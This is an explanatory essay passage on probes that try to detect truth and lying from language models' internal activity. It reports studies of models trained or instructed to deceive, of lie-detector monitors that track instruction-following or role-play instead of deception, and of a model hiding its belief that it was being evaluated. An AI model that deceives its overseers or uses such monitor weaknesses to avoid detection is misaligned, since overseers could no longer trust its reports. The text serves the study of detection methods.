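| What the state has to match | Before the move | After the move, before the news spreads | After the news spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is the capital | right | wrong | wrong |
| Which city people believe is the capital | right | right | wrong |
| Which word people now write | right | right | wrong |
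| Which word people wrote in the training text | right | right | right |

In the last two rows, the model is interpreted as representing statistics about words. On one interpretation, an old model gradually becomes wrong as people's writing habits change. On the other, it can be wrong only if it failed to learn its training text properly, so no change in the world or the language can make it wrong. The first seems closer to how people judge a predictor, since we test it on text it hasn't seen. But the loss that adjusted the model's weights came only from its training text, so the model was never rewarded for matching text that people wrote later.

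Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worrying about exactly which content a state has is misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. Leaving the content unspecified does no harm in much research, since all four rows agree before the capital moves. But an engineer deciding how to fix the model after the move needs to be more specific. The engineer has to update it as soon as the capital moves if it is meant to name the capital, but should wait until people start writing "Kraków" if it is meant to predict what they will write.

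## Truth detectors that tracked the expected answer

When a language model gives a false answer, it may have had no information about the true one, or it may have had that information and answered falsely anyway. The answer alone doesn't show which, so researchers fit probes to models' internal activity to try to detect whether an answer is true or whether the model is lying. Such a probe is itself a tracking system. Its target is truth or deception, and its native environment is the set of examples researchers fitted it to. Several results from 2026 suggest that its cue is often something other than truth or deception.

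### How a truth probe works

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, h, for every token. Fitting a probe takes four steps.

1. Collect prompts or statements for which the truth is known, and label each one 1 or 0.
2. Run the model on them and record h at one layer and one position, often the last token before the answer.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b for which the formula P(label = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)) best matches the labels. Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results.
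4. Keep w and b fixed and apply them to the model's activity on new examples.

This is logistic regression, and the model itself doesn't change. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) also describes a simpler version, the mass-mean probe, in which w is the average activity for deceptive answers minus the average for truthful ones.

Researchers usually evaluate probes by *AUROC*, the same measure as the AUC of the X-ray classifiers. It is the chance that a random example labelled 1 gets a higher score than a random example labelled 0, so a probe that puts every such pair in the wrong order has an AUROC of 0.

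Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to a model's activity under contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that these probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception that wasn't in the fitting data. But it also cites two 2026 studies that found scores of about 0.37 in other settings. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on conversations in which a model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, and most of the probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19.

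A guessing probe would get about half the pairs right, so scores that low aren't the result of guessing. One possible explanation is that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

### One probe with two names

Jayabahu uses a game to show that there is a simpler explanation. The prompt tells a model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the flag's value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. It answers with a letter, and which letter stands for which value changes on every trial. Some models learned the game through reward, earning 1 point for a true answer to an ally and 1.5 for a false answer to a rival, and losing points for doing the reverse. Others only received instructions to deceive rivals.

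Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe using only the trials with allies, labelling each one with the true value of the flag. A second researcher fits a probe to the same trials, but labels each one with the answer that the task calls for. With allies, the task always calls for the truth, so the two lists of labels are identical. The same activity, labels and method produce the same w and b, so the two probes are identical too. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. The history of Dretske's bacterium similarly fitted two descriptions, but here the whole history is a few hundred labelled trials, and anyone can check that the labels match.

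With rivals, the answer that the task calls for is always the opposite of the truth. Here are five invented trials.

| Rival trial | True value | Answer called for | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

To score the probe as a truth probe, we compare each trial whose true value is 1 (A, B and C) with each trial whose true value is 0 (D and E), which gives six pairs. The trial whose true value is 1 has the higher score in only one pair, C and D, so the AUROC is 1/6, or about 0.17.

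To score it as a probe for the expected answer, we use the same six pairs, but now D and E should have the higher scores. They do in the five pairs that counted against the probe before, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The same holds for any scores. Let s be the score of a random rival trial whose true value is 1, and t the score of one whose true value is 0. Then

AUROC for truth = P(s > t) + ½P(s = t)

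AUROC for the answer called for = P(t > s) + ½P(s = t).

Either s is larger, t is larger or they are equal, so the two AUROCs add up to exactly one. Jayabahu measured both at 751 combinations of model and layer, and the sum never differed from one by more than rounding error. This only confirms that the code worked, since the result follows from the labels. The result also depends on there being only two answers. If the flag had three values, knowing the truth wouldn't tell us which false answer the task required.

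We can't infer from the sum which of the two AUROCs will be high. In the game, two models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the flag's value. Probes fitted to these models' ally trials had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. So a probe fitted to truthful answers can track the truth elsewhere, but the fitting data don't guarantee that it will.

A third possibility is that the probe tracks the answer the model actually gives. A model that plays the game perfectly always gives the answer called for, so its trials can't distinguish these two possibilities either.

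### What a score near zero shows

The clearest case is a version of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, that learned through reward to answer every rival falsely. At its last layer, the probe fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth across three training runs. If the activity had carried no information about the flag, we would expect an AUROC close to 0.5. The probe instead put nearly every pair in the wrong order, so reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.994. The activity therefore did carry information about the true value.

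Reversing the scores wouldn't produce a good truth probe, however, because the reversed probe would be wrong about allies. Jayabahu instead fitted new probes to both ally and rival trials, labelled with the true value. The new probes scored 1.000 on the same rival trials in all three runs.

These probes had about twice as many examples to learn from, roughly 700 instead of 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. The experiment shows that a linear probe can recover the flag's value, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The new probe also can't be working out the truth just by adding up signs of the expected answer and of who is asking. The expected answer is true when an ally asks and false when a rival asks, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the right result in all four combinations.

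The probes' accuracy depended on the layer too. In the models whose probes came out reversed, probes fitted to ally trials also ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers and went wrong only at later ones. A researcher who looked only at the last layer might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

The prompt states the flag's value, so the successful probes may just be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to work out the value. For example, a prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the flag is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In a version of Gemma instructed to deceive, probes fitted to both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. When the prompt stated the value, they could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the later layers contain a result the model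 computed. But no model in this version of the game deceived rivals reliably, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the most striking case.

The effect of changing a prompt can look like a change in the model. Jayabahu gave 14 differently worded instructions to Llama-3.1-8B and fitted a new probe to the ally trials for each. On rival trials, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted once under another instruction and kept fixed, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one instruction, the new probe and the fixed probe were both right about every ally trial in the test, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. This is another case of underspecification, like the X-ray networks that did equally well in Boston but very differently in Spain.

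The probes scored low on the model that denied its hazardous knowledge, and Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of a plain fabrication is the reverse of its representation of such a denial. The scores don't establish this, because the probes may have learned some other property that accompanied lying in the fitting data and honesty in the test. The model's activity did distinguish the two kinds of answer. When the researchers asked the model whether it had just been deceptive and fitted a probe to half of these conversations, that probe scored about 0.94 on the other half.

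### Flat-earthers and square brackets

Probes fitted to honest and deceptive instructions have a related weakness, because their labels record what the instruction was and not whether the model lied. Suppose the two instructions are equally common. Let d₁ be the proportion of answers that are lies when the instruction is to be honest, and d₂ the proportion when it is to deceive. The label then agrees with the model's actual behaviour in a proportion

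½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of cases. If the model always obeys, this equals one, and "the instruction was to deceive" and "the model lied" have identical labels. Jayabahu also applied such probes to inserted responses that didn't state any value for the flag, so that there was no lie to detect. The probes could still tell the two instructions apart.

Role-play gives a model a reason to say false things without an instruction to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes would detect falsehoods from a model playing a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They used 15 such personas and three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 answers. The researchers then tested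 eight probes from earlier work.

On Llama, most of these probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed a prompt to be a helpful assistant, and every false one followed a prompt to play a persona, so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt rather than whether the answer was true. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the persona's prompt. For example, the model's own statement that the Moon landing was real now followed an instruction to be a conspiracy theorist. Several scores fell sharply when the prompts were matched in this way.

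Three further tests examined what the probes responded to. In the first, the model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the researchers compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. The second used a game that made false answers more likely than true ones. In the third, the model played a character who privately held a false belief but was free to say something else. The first test had 400 examples and the others had 200 each. On Llama, every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests.

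| What the probe was fitted to | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply when asked "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
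| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

The AUROCs in the table are for Llama. In the bracket test, the first five probes usually ranked falsehoods that followed instructions above truths that violated them. Much of what these probes detected seems to have been whether the model followed instructions.

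The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' repair. They added examples in which the prompt orders the model to answer "No" to everything, followed by a question whose correct answer is "Yes", such as whether oxygen has the symbol O. The fitting data included both replies, each labelled by whether it was correct. In these examples, the true reply was therefore always both unlikely and contrary to the prompt.

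Since the researchers designed these examples to separate truth from obedience and likelihood, the perfect score on the bracket test isn't surprising. The improvement on the personas is better evidence, because the fitting data contained no personas. A version of the probe that also used chemical symbols averaged at least 0.900 on each of the three models. It scored lower on some fictional worlds, with only 0.693 when Gemma 3 played a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

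Other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three special tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. The three tests hadn't detected whatever caused the low score.

More variety in the fitting data doesn't necessarily help. Moustafa and colleagues fitted probes to fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, separately and together. The full mixture wasn't the best choice on any of their four test sets, and it was the worst on average at the shallower of the two layers they tried. Jayabahu and von Klinski and colleagues made a more specific change by adding examples in which a suspected cue conflicted with the truth.

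### Sarcasm, recital and translation

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on harmless falsehoods from Llama 3.3 70B. One probe was fitted to contrasting instructions and the other to role-play scenarios. A false sentence isn't always a lie, and all the test examples counted as honest, so every alarm was a false one.

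| What the model was doing | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Being openly sarcastic | 87–100% with both probes |
| Playing a game of "wrong answers only" | 87–100% with both probes |
| Reciting a character's lie as an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% with both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% with the role-play probe, 4% with the instruction probe |
| Speaking as an alien new to Earth | under 36% with both probes |
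| Paraphrasing somebody else's lie | under 36% with both probes |
| Translating somebody else's lie into Spanish | under 36% with both probes |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes don't detect an intention to deceive. They may respond to falsehood, to role-play or to the subject of deception. The probes responded differently to recital and translation, although in both cases the model passes on a lie that came from elsewhere. The actor differs from the translator both in repeating the lie word for word and in playing a part, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters. Asking a translator to copy out the English original would help to separate them.

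Whether these alarms are errors depends on what the probe is for. The same scores could make it good at detecting false statements but useless for detecting deception. A detector of false statements should respond to "wrong answers only", since what it gets is false, but a detector of deception shouldn't, since everyone knows the answers are meant to be wrong.

### The probe's errors and the model's

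A truth probe and the model it reads are separate systems, so a mistake in one needn't be a mistake in the other. People build the probe to detect truth, so it is wrong when it ranks a falsehood above a truth, just as the fuel gauge is wrong when it registers water as fuel. An experiment can show what the probe tracks, but neither that result nor the probe's name establishes what the model's own state represents.

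In Jayabahu's game, three things happen when a rival asks about a flag whose value is 1.

| | What happens | Is it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | It says that the value is 0 | False, as the task requires |
| The probe fitted to ally trials | It scores the trial as it would one whose value is 0 | Wrong about the truth, right about the answer called for |
| The model's activity | It carries the information that the value is 1 | Correct, if it represents the flag at all |

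The evidence indicates that the model's activity distinguished the flag's two values well, so someone who concluded that the model misrepresented the flag would be misinterpreting the probe by treating its output as the model's own view.

The successful probe shows that the activity carries information about the flag. This doesn't settle what the activity represents either, because Harding's criteria also require that the model use the information and that the activity could be wrong. Jayabahu tested whether the model uses it by adding the probe's direction to the model's activity. In the version of Gemma that always deceived rivals, this made at most two answers in a thousand truthful, although stronger interventions did change another model's answers. In a model that had only been instructed to deceive, the probe fitted to allies alone had a much larger effect on the answers, even though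 it tracked the truth less well. These interventions were the same on every trial, so they might simply have made one answer more likely. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the state that the successful probe reads.

For role-play, one also has to decide whose beliefs count. Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, which they call its *default belief*. They chose this definition for safety, since a falsehood can harm a user whatever the model's reason for it. A probe that followed the flat-earther's beliefs would fail their test, but it might still track something real about what the model was doing. Its failure wouldn't show that the default belief is what the model "really" believes when it plays a part.

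Even a probe that scores perfectly on their test could be tracking either the truth or what the assistant would say by default. The researchers wanted to know whether probes could recover knowledge that the model had, so they kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly. The two therefore have identical labels in their data, and the argument about allies applies here as well. Questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would separate them. On those questions, a monitor for lies should follow the assistant's mistaken belief, while a monitor for false information should follow the facts.

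### Reading activity in practice

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work it expects to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect internal activity. The team also uses such methods to investigate incidents, where it often matters what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

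Anthropic runs monitors that rely on such readings, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), a British government guide to monitoring AI systems in general, describes the effectiveness and limits of many techniques as poorly understood.

Some newer tools produce sentences instead of scores. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method in which one copy of Claude, the company's language model, turns a pattern of activity into a written explanation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the explanation alone. Nobody can check the explanation directly, because nobody knows what the activity encodes, so training rewards a close reconstruction instead. This method doesn't need labels such as "true" and "false", but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the truth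 and the expected answer always coincided in the training text, an explanation that mentioned either one might allow an equally good reconstruction.

Anthropic used these explanations when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that the explanations revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. Such checks are most informative when they include situations where competing hypotheses predict different results, as the rival trials did for the truth probes.
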